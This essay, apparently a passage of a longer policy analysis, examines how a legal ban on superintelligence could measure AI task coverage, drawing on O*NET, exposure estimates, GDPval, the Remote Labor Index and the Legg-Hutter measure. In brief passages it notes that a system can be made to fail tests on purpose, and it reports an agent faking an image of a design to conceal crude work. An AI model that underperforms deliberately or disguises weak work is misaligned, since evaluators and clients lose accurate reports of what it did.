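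Filters of this kind suit economists who want to know where AI might have an effect, but they are a poor choice for a ban. They select work that AI is good for, so almost any capable system would cover a large share of the tasks. A legislature would do better with a test that describes the work without mentioning AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), for example, scores each task statement on how far the worker carries something out or evaluates it, and separately on whether AI could do it. Both types of work included tasks that AI could do and tasks that it couldn't, so the type of work didn't determine whether AI could do it.

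It is still unclear whether setting up a ventilator is cognitive work, because the nurse uses hands and judgement together and the database has a single entry for both.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Economists who study AI with this database usually estimate a task's *exposure*, roughly whether AI could make it much faster. The best-known estimates are still those in "GPTs are GPTs". Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had human annotators and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task took with no loss of quality. In their main measure, a task counted fully if the model alone was enough and by half if it needed extra software. They estimated that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half. When tasks that needed extra software didn't count, the annotators and GPT-4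 agreed on 81% of tasks, but agreement was easy because most tasks were unexposed, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22.

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that these figures measure what was technically feasible in early 2023. Economists were nevertheless still using them in 2026, according to Mouchel and colleagues, who had seven newer models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent release. They then adjusted the results towards observed use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and calculated how many Americans work in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. The answer depended heavily on how much a task should count if AI can speed it up only with extra software:

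| Weight for tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle which weight is right. A drafter faces the same choice when deciding how much help a system may have in a test. The clause about easy modification in the summary of S. 5493 suggests that the bill's sponsors would allow at least some extra software.

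Estimates of exposure also depend on how tasks are rated. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) simulated people working on tasks with a language model, instead of having a model apply a written rubric. In the simulations, 46.6% of occupations had at least half of their tasks moderately or highly exposed, meaning a time saving of 25% or more. The figure was 68.7% under the rubric.

Anthropic instead measures how much people actually use AI for each task. It matches anonymized Claude traffic to O*NET tasks and calls the result "observed exposure". A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task more or less automatically and half weight if Claude assists. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings implied that language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. For 30%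 of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, it was zero. Low use doesn't prove that AI is incapable, because legal rules or a need for human checks can keep people from using it for work it could speed up. The 2023 ratings gave authorizing drug refills the top score, and Anthropic's researchers thought that was right in principle, but they hadn't seen Claude do it.

Observed exposure also misses tasks that the 2023 ratings gave no potential. Mouchel and colleagues note that such a task still scores zero, however much people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had any observed exposure.

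Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has added other measures. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users and asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the survey is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

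A ban on superintelligence depends on whether AI does a task *better than people*, and neither exposure nor use measures that. A model that produces rough first drafts can halve the time a lawyer spends on a contract and still write worse contracts than the lawyer. People also give AI work they would do better themselves, because AI is cheap. "Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" comes closer to measuring this, since workers rated AI output on 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks. But it counts a rating of 7 or more as a success, which doesn't show that the AI beat a person's attempt at the same example.

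To calculate coverage properly, evaluators would have to write realistic examples of each task, have people and the AI attempt them, and have judges compare the results without knowing which were the AI's. With ten examples per statement, this would take about 188,000 comparisons. Testing a random sample of statements would take much less work. If all statements had equal weight and the evaluators could get a reliable verdict on each one sampled, a sample of 400 would estimate overall coverage to within about five percentage points.

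### New work and disappearing work

An occupational list can lag behind the economy. O*NET's occupations follow a federal classification from 2018, and OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) opened a review for a possible revision in 2028. A new occupation can therefore go a decade without its own entry. The programme's own statistics can make its data look more current than they are. O*NET (2024) reported an average of 730 occupations updated each year from 2003 to 2023, but it counted a change to any part of an occupation's data as an update, and most of those occupations had no new survey.

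The direct effect on a coverage score is probably small. Version 31.0 has a separate file of 338 new or revised tasks that are candidates for future surveys. If all of them were added to the list with equal weights, they would make up less than 2% of it. But staff may well have missed other new tasks.

Job adverts could reveal new work sooner. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the tasks from an advert and estimate how much of each one AI could perform. One advert yielded six tasks, including regular reporting on personnel matters and building automated tools. Adverts describe what an employer hopes for, which may differ from what the new employee does, so somebody would still have to check the results. O*NET, the official programme, has also used AI alongside human experts to identify new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations,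 according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

The opposite problem seems more serious to me than the delay, in that tasks could leave the list because AI has taken them over.

O*NET now keeps a task statement after a survey only if its relevance rating is at least 25%. The cut-off used to be 10%, and raising it affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations that received new ratings in the same release. If workers handed a task over to AI, fewer of them would report doing it, and its rating could fall below the cut-off.

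If the list has 100 tasks and an AI system is better than people at 80 of them, its coverage is 0.8. Suppose workers come to rely on the system for 40 of those 80 tasks and stop doing them, so the tasks are removed from the list. The system is now better at 40 of the remaining 60 tasks, and its coverage has fallen to 0.67. A statute could prevent this by specifying a single release of the database, but the list would then never include new work.

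Eloundou and colleagues question whether a job divides completely into tasks. Some skills may be so taken for granted that nobody writes them down. In Anthropic's June survey, people with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced workers were also more likely to mention building trust and managing people as things AI can't replicate. A system could conceivably beat people at every listed task in an office and still be unable to run the office.

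### Other countries and life outside work

The database describes work in the American economy, which is awkward for a treaty and perhaps for a British statute. Drafters could add other classifications, such as the International Labour Organization's or the European Union's. This might not change the coverage much, because much office work is similar across rich countries, but it would better represent subsistence farming and informal trading. The drafters would also have to remove duplicates, or a task that appeared in three lists would count three times. Even the American list contains duplicates, such as an identical statement about involving parent volunteers for kindergarten and elementary school teachers.

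Unpaid work and private life are also missing, though they account for much of what people ask AI to do. In Anthropic's June data, personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Some unpaid work has a paid equivalent, since childcare workers and cooks have their own entries. Other tasks, such as deciding whether to marry or making up with a brother, have none.

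Time-use surveys, in which people record everything they did in a day, would fill part of this gap and let a drafter weight activities by the minutes spent on them. However, their categories are much broader than task statements, and sleeping and watching television take up a large share of the minutes. The drafter would have to decide which of the remaining activities are tasks that one person can do meaningfully better than another. It is hard to say, for example, what it would mean for an AI to outperform all humans at having dinner with friends.

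Crime and warfare are more troubling omissions, given why people want a ban. The surveys cover only lawful civilian jobs. By 2016, O*NET had linked more than 11,000 military job codes to related civilian occupations, to help people leaving the armed forces find work. Those links are useful for an army cook or mechanic, but there is no civilian job of directing artillery fire, and no official list of occupations includes crimes such as blackmail.

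One reply is that criminals and soldiers mostly use ordinary skills. Fraud requires persuasion, and penetration testers break into computer systems legally for a living. A system that surpassed people across the whole database would therefore probably be good at crime too. But a system could be extremely dangerous while surpassing people at only a few entries. If the 923 occupations with detailed data were weighted equally, surpassing every human penetration tester would add about 0.1 percentage points to a system's coverage.

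## Weighting tasks by their economic value

Equal weights count an occupation with two thousand workers as much as one with two million. To avoid this, a drafter can keep the list of paid work but weight each task by the spending on it. In the coverage formula, wᵢ is then the spending on task group i divided by total spending on all groups.

The main advantage of weighting tasks by economic value is that minor chores can't outweigh important work just by being numerous. An occupational list has an entry for e-mailing customers about a shipment and another for running a patient's life support. If every entry counted equally, a system could reach a majority by mastering thousands of entries like the first. Economic weights also keep a chore from counting for more when it is split into ten entries, because the ten would share the same wages.

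Weighting tasks by the wages they earn also captures some of what people fear from advanced AI, including the loss of their income. If a system outperforms people at tasks that earn half of all wages, those wages could be at risk. A system that outperforms people at half the tasks on an unweighted list might threaten hardly anyone's income.

### What "economically valuable" could mean

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the Charter dates from 2018, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since published principles that put less weight on AGI. But the definition is still in use. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought its September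 model likely marked the onset of AGI, and cites the Charter's wording as the goal. A ban on superintelligence could use the same wording but require a larger margin over humans.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" could use economic value as a filter or as a weight. A filter would admit any task that somebody pays for, and each admitted task could then count once, whereas a weight would make a $10,000 task count a thousand times as much as a $10 one. The word "most" presumably means more than half of the valuable work, but it could be misread as meaning the work that is most valuable.

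If a definition weights tasks by economic value, there are at least four ways to measure that value. Employment is the number of people who do a task, and hours are the time they spend on it. The wage bill is what employers pay them for that time. Market price is what customers pay for the result, and it also covers equipment and profit.

Suppose an economy has two tasks. A million people each spend 500 hours a year answering customer queries for $20 an hour, and firms that outsource the work pay $30 an hour. Another 200,000 people each spend 1,000 hours a year drafting contracts for $80 an hour, and their clients pay $300 an hour.

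| Type of weight | Customer queries | Contracts | Weight of queries | Weight of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1,000,000 people | 200,000 people | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Hours | 500 million | 200 million | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Wage bill | $10 billion | $16 billion | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Market price | $15 billion | $60 billion | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Answering queries is the bigger task by employment and hours, while drafting contracts is bigger by wages and price. A system that beats people at queries but not at contracts would therefore have a coverage of 0.83 by employment, 0.71 by hours, 0.38 by wages and 0.20 by price. If the threshold were "most", whoever wrote the law could make that system legal or illegal by choosing which official statistic to use for the weights.

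Each measure distorts the weights. Employment counts someone who answers one query a week as much as someone who answers queries all week. Counting hours avoids this, but few official surveys record how long people spend on each task. The wage bill reproduces inequalities in pay, so an hour of a banker's work might count as much as a carer's whole day. Market price has the same problem, and many tasks have no price of their own because firms sell only the finished product. The wage bill is probably the easiest to use, since governments already publish wages by occupation, though hours seem fairer to badly paid work.

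### GDPval

OpenAI has also built a benchmark for economically valuable work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2024. From each sector, it includes up to five occupations, chosen because they have the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include software developers, lawyers and nurses, earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

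GDPval used GPT-4o to sort each occupation's O*NET tasks into digital and non-digital, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight. A task's weight is the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its maximum. For example, a task with a frequency of 3.5 out of 7, an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 80% would have a weight of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7.

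A drafter could use the same method to divide an occupation's wages among its tasks. If the scores of all the tasks in the occupation added up to 14, this task would make up 5% of the job. If the occupation's workers earned a total of $20 billion a year, the task's weight would be $1 billion. This weight doesn't quite measure what employers pay for the task, because a very important task can take up hardly any of a worker's paid time.

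Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the GDPval tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. The median task took an expert four hours, and the longest took 605 hours.

For the main results, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled products from the AI and the professional on 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because some models' products had recognizable features, and those from xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Two experts who graded the same product agreed about 71% of the time.

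The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged 47.6% of its products to be at least as good as the human's. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They called about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis, but the win rate counts these the same as minor failures.

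Later models scored above 50%, and the best reached about 74% in an updated set of results. OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but according to EconoTimes (2026), the company's announcement of Astra gave no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work.

GDPval uses economic value to choose which occupations to include, but it doesn't weight its results by GDP or any other measure of value. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what each task was worth by multiplying the time it took by the occupation's median wage. The estimates ranged from $12.59 to $4,114.20 in the graded set, but every task counts equally.

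GDPval also can't show by itself that a system meets the Charter's definition. American wages total more than $10 trillion a year, so the 44 occupations account for less than a third of them. Even if a system won every comparison, most paid work would remain untested. The system might well be good at the rest too, but a prosecutor would need other evidence to prove it.

There is a little evidence on whether GDPval tracks social consequences. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments tended to increase their use of the company's most advanced models faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7,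 so the true correlation could be zero. The study also measured business use rather than social consequences, and a firm can use AI heavily without cutting anyone's job or pay.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that clients had already bought, including architectural plans, product designs, animated videos and data analysis. Most are samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and about $633.

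The researchers left out projects that required physical work, teamwork or conversations with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results.

For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded. It succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "a reasonable client" would accept it. Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these judgements and took 11 minutes over each on average. The researchers had first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

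Mazeika and colleagues published the share of projects that each AI agent completed and the total price of those projects. The full set of projects, completed or not, was worth $143,991. Readers can use these results to calculate coverage with either equal weights or price weights.

| Agent | Share of projects | Value of completed projects | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
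| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Weighting projects by price cuts every agent's coverage by more than half, because the projects they completed were mostly cheap. It also changes the ranking, with Grok 4 ahead of GPT-5 by number of projects but behind it by value. The gap between those two amounts to about one project, so it is weak evidence of which model is better, but coverage falls for all six agents.

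Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the result to July 2026, two months before Astra came out, and puts the top score at 16.1%.

Part of the increase may come from a better test setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. A legal test would have to specify such conditions. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the pass mark by testing its system on a small budget.

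The evaluators also need to be human, at least for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it gave older models about the right score. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only somebody who opened the 3D model could see how crude the real design was.

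### Why the two measures disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both presented as tests of economically valuable work, and both compare AI's work with a paid professional's. In papers published at about the same time, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index.

The greater length of freelance projects can't explain much of the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as the time a project had taken a human increased, and if anything rose slightly.

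The kind of work seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or something similar. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video, audio and 3D modelling, where an agent has to operate specialized software and notice when the result looks wrong. Evaluators found that about 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. The agents did much better at writing reports and coding interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

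The grading probably adds to the difference. GDPval grades work by which of two products an expert prefers, and experts agree only 71% of the time, so weaker work will sometimes win by luck. This is less likely under the Remote Labor Index's acceptance standard.

Both benchmarks count a tie as a success in their headline results. This is consistent with "match or exceed" in the summary of S. 5493, but not with "outperform" in the Charter.

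If a statute banned systems that can do "most economically valuable work" without naming a test, the prosecution could cite GDPval scores of over 70% and the defence could cite Remote Labor Index scores of under 20%. Neither side would be misrepresenting the evidence, but both could be wrong about the economy as a whole. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate whole professions. Patwardhan and colleagues found some support for this concern. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out context such as where to find the data.

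For *GDPx*, a third benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose tasks from the few sectors they expect to produce the first trillion dollars of AI revenue. They think it is a mistake to select tasks by share of GDP or from an occupational database. The benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and software engineering, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November.

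This weighting is sensible for investors, who want to know where AI will make money. For a ban, the problem is that the task set depends on a forecast about the technology being judged under the law. Choosing tasks by their exposure to AI has the same defect. The weighting also resembles the careless reading of the Charter, in which "most economically valuable work" means the most lucrative part.

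### When AI makes a task cheap

Every measure so far weights tasks by prices or wages from a time when people did the work. Once AI does the work, those prices and wages change, and so do the weights.

Suppose people buy two tasks at $5,000 each, and an AI system surpasses humans at the first. The system's coverage is 5,000/10,000, or 50%. Its owner then offers to do the first task for $100, and every customer accepts. Total spending falls to $5,100, and the system's coverage falls to 100/5,100, or about 2%. The system is exactly as capable as it was before. With a price of p for the first task, its coverage is:

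coverage = p / (p + 5,000)

As p approaches zero, so does the coverage. This is the opposite of what a ban needs, because a system would fall further below the pass mark as it became cheaper and more widespread. A company close to the pass mark could make its model legal again by cutting the price. Wages and hours are even worse weights, because once nobody earns a wage from the first task, its weight is zero, and so is the system's coverage.

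The example is plausible because the average project in the Remote Labor Index cost about $633 when a freelancer did it, while the newer agents had budgets of $50 or $150. Prices could fall a long way as AI systems learn to complete more of these projects.

Higher demand can offset the fall. If customers bought 50 times as much of the first task at $100, spending on it would return to $5,000 and coverage to 50%. That might happen with software, since most firms want more programs than they can afford, but it is unlikely with tax returns. A system's legality could then depend on whether it was good at writing software or preparing tax returns, which would be odd.

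In principle, a drafter could weight tasks by what they are worth to the buyer instead of what the buyer pays. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*. A customer who was willing to pay $5,000 and now pays $100 gains a surplus of at least $4,900, so the task is still worth at least $5,000 and coverage stays at about 50%. But an invoice shows only the price, so the surplus has to be estimated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year, but that figure covers the technology as a whole, and a legal test would need a separate one for each task.

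The practical fix is to use base-year weights. The law would pick a year before AI had changed prices much and keep that year's weights. Each task would still count for $5,000, and the system's coverage would stay at 50% whatever its owner charged.

Mazeika and colleagues use a fixed set of projects and prices in this way for a measure they call "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole set:

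autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the human costs)

For the two tasks, autoflation is 1 − (100 + 5,000)/10,000 = 49%. Unlike coverage at current prices, autoflation rises as AI gets cheaper. But it depends on the price the owner charges, so it doesn't measure what the system can do. If the owner charged $4,000 for the first task, autoflation would be only 10%, while coverage with base-year weights would still be 50%.

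A recent base year would underweight tasks that AI does well, because AI had probably already lowered the price of some writing and programming by 2026. An earlier base year would reflect an older economy. With either, work that didn't exist in the base year would have no weight.

Suppose that by 2032 people also spend $10,000 on a new task, such as supervising AI systems, and that humans are still better at it. With the old weights, the system's coverage remains 50%. If the new task is weighted at its 2032 price and the others keep their base-year prices, coverage is 5,000/20,000, or 25%. If every task is weighted at its 2032 price, coverage is 100/15,100, or less than 1%. The second method seems the most reasonable to me, but someone would have to adjust for inflation and decide when a new task has arrived.

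Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained too narrowly on it, would probably have the general abilities to take on new jobs as they appeared. If so, an old list of tasks would still identify the right systems. The argument is less convincing if the definition requires an AI to do only most of the work, because the new jobs might depend on the abilities it lacks.

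The larger drawback is that base-year weights no longer describe the current economy. If customers now spend $100 on a task, its base-year weight of $5,000 is a poor guide to how many people's incomes depend on it. Economic weights were appealing partly because they track social consequences, and a drafter who uses base-year weights to keep the denominator from shrinking gives up much of that benefit.

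### Work that has little or no price

Economic weights work worst for abilities that matter a great deal but that few people pay for, such as basic research. Once a mathematician publishes a theorem, everyone can use it for free, so its price is almost no guide to its value. A field of 2,000 mathematicians who earn $120,000 each has a wage bill of $240 million, or about 0.002% of $10 trillion. A system that surpassed all of them would gain about 0.002 percentage points of coverage.

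Harmful abilities are a greater problem, as they are for a list based on occupations. Blackmail has no lawful market price, and GDP leaves out the proceeds of most crime, so a list weighted by economic value would give tasks like blackmail a weight of zero.

Present systems already show how weighting tasks by wages could distort the verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Under that weighting, neither this result nor Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath would add much to the model's coverage.

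A defender of economic weights could repeat the reply that criminals mostly use ordinary skills, and add that some of those skills are expensive. GDPx includes cybersecurity and biology because Kan and colleagues expect them to be lucrative, so commercial value and danger overlap. It also covers AI research that could lead a system to improve itself. But the overlap is partial, since none of GDPx's eleven fields is political manipulation. Spending on defence also depends on the threats people already know about, so it is not much help with a new one.

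A drafter could also assign a price to the harm. Regulators do something similar when they put a dollar value on a human life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If an ability created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, its weight would be $10 billion, the same as the wage bill for customer queries in the earlier example. If the chance were 1 in 100, the weight would be $100 billion. Experts could easily disagree about the chance by more than a factor of ten, and the weight would then depend almost entirely on whose estimate the drafter used.

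The more promising reply is that a general task set doesn't have to identify every dangerous system. A ban can measure general ability by economic value and deal with harmful abilities in a separate clause, as S. 5493 does for the disempowerment of humanity. This approach is sensible, but the separate clause would have to be strict enough to work alone, because a system might learn to break into a power grid well before it could design a ring that a jeweller's client would accept.

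## Counting all possible tasks

The task sets so far are all based on things people already do, either with their minds or for a living. But a superintelligent system might matter most for things nobody has ever done, such as coordinating a million copies of itself or designing a new organism to order. No test battery or occupational database includes either task, so some theorists of machine intelligence count every possible task.

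An open-ended set of tasks is also harder to cheat than a closed list. A system can be built just to pass the tests on a closed list, and can just as easily be made to fail them on purpose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the first problem with random numbers. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter have a similar worry about IQ tests, because a computer could pass them with separate programs for number series, analogies and shape puzzles, and be useless at everything else.

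Legg and Hutter also hoped to avoid choosing what to test. They say the choice of problems and weights in a conventional intelligence test depends on the designers' culture, values and theories. Including every possible task removes the need to choose problems, but the tasks still need weights, which are harder to choose for an infinite list than for a finite one.

### Why tasks can't all count equally

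On a list of 100 tasks, "essentially all" might mean 95. An infinite list has no total to take 95% of.

A drafter who numbers the tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on forever cannot give them equal weights that add up to 1. If each weight is zero, the total is zero, and if each is any positive number, the total is infinite. In mathematical terms, no uniform probability distribution exists on a countably infinite set, which is an infinite set whose members can be numbered in this way.

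The drafter could instead work through the list in order and see what share the system passes in the long run. Take a system that passes every even-numbered task and fails every odd-numbered one. In the usual order, its share is 1/2. Now put the same tasks in a different order, with two even numbers before each odd one:

2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 5, …

Every task is still on the list exactly once. Task 999, for example, has moved from 999th place to 1,500th. But the system now passes two out of every three tasks. With nineteen even-numbered tasks before each odd one, the share would be 95%, and a court could find that the system passes "essentially all" tasks. Unlike whole numbers, tasks have no customary order, so whoever numbers them decides the result.

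Comparing AI with humans causes another problem, because the result can depend entirely on whether a tie counts. Suppose there is a separate task for each n, which is to repeat back a list of n random digits. Beyond some length, no person could read the list in a lifetime and no given computer could store it, so both fail. If a tie counts, as it does under "match or exceed", even a pocket calculator passes all but a finite number of these tasks. If the system has to do better than humans, any machine that could be built would pass only a finite number. The share of tasks passed is therefore 100% for every system under the first wording and 0% under the second, whatever order the tasks are counted in.

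Equal weights can be useless even on a finite list. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for search methods. If every possible problem counts the same, and no method checks the same place twice, then all methods do equally well on average. Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first prize turns up in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. A brilliant searcher does no better than someone opening boxes at random, because the contents of one box are no guide to the next. If a law weighted all possible problems like this, no system could outperform a careful human, and the ban would never apply.

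Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. This is a good reply, and real problems rarely resemble the boxes. Someone who has lost their keys knows to check a coat pocket before the freezer. But if some problems have to count for more than others, the main question becomes how to weight them.

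### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the landed coins are the observations, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and adjust. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this format, so an environment can stand for a task.

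The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V is between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, the weight is about one in a million.

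This is the coverage formula with an infinite list of tasks. The weight w becomes 2^(−K(μ)), and the share s becomes V, although V measures reward and involves no comparison with humans. The weights add up to at most 1, so the sum is finite.

Legg and Hutter justify the larger weights for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that makes the simple guess will do well on a measure that gives simple environments more weight. "Simple" describes the environment's rules rather than how hard it is to do well there. An environment with very complicated rules could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

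*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Preferring simple explanations may be good advice for a scientist, but it is much less clear that a court should give simple tasks more weight when deciding whether a system is dangerous enough to ban.

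The measure separates general systems from narrow ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A basic learning program that kept track of which actions had worked would score higher.

Weights that add up to 1 also limit how open-ended an infinite list can be. If the first task has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the first five tasks account for 97% of the total. A system that passed only those five would pass "essentially all" tasks by weight. The Legg-Hutter weights are spread over far more environments, but on every such list some finite set of tasks has 95% of the weight. That set may still be much too large for anyone to train on, which is the practical advantage over an ordinary list.

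Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which will stop. A longer search may find a shorter program, but a tester can't know in general whether a still shorter one exists. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

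No one knows what a human would score, either. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in handling signals from the human senses. If they are right, a law that used this measure could classify a program as superintelligent for being good at abstract games that people find baffling.

### How the weights depend on the reference machine

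The length of a program depends on its language, which is set by the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes every K, and so every weight. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so the shortest program for an environment can grow by at most the translator's length. But each added bit halves the weight, so with a translator of only 20 bits, a weight can shrink by a factor of about a million.

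Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that using a different machine could change which of two agents ranked higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems, as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be with an unsuitable machine. They describe an environment in which one particular first action leads to a reward of zero forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, say 99.9%. An agent that takes the wrong first action scores at most 0.001, and any other agent scores at least 0.999.

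The wrong action can be whichever one AIXI takes. AIXI is a theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. When the measure uses the rigged machine instead, AIXI scores close to zero.

Leike and Hutter can also make almost any agent score close to the maximum. They take an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, following the policy is nearly the best any agent can do, even if the policy is to do nothing. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is one of the two people the measure is named after.

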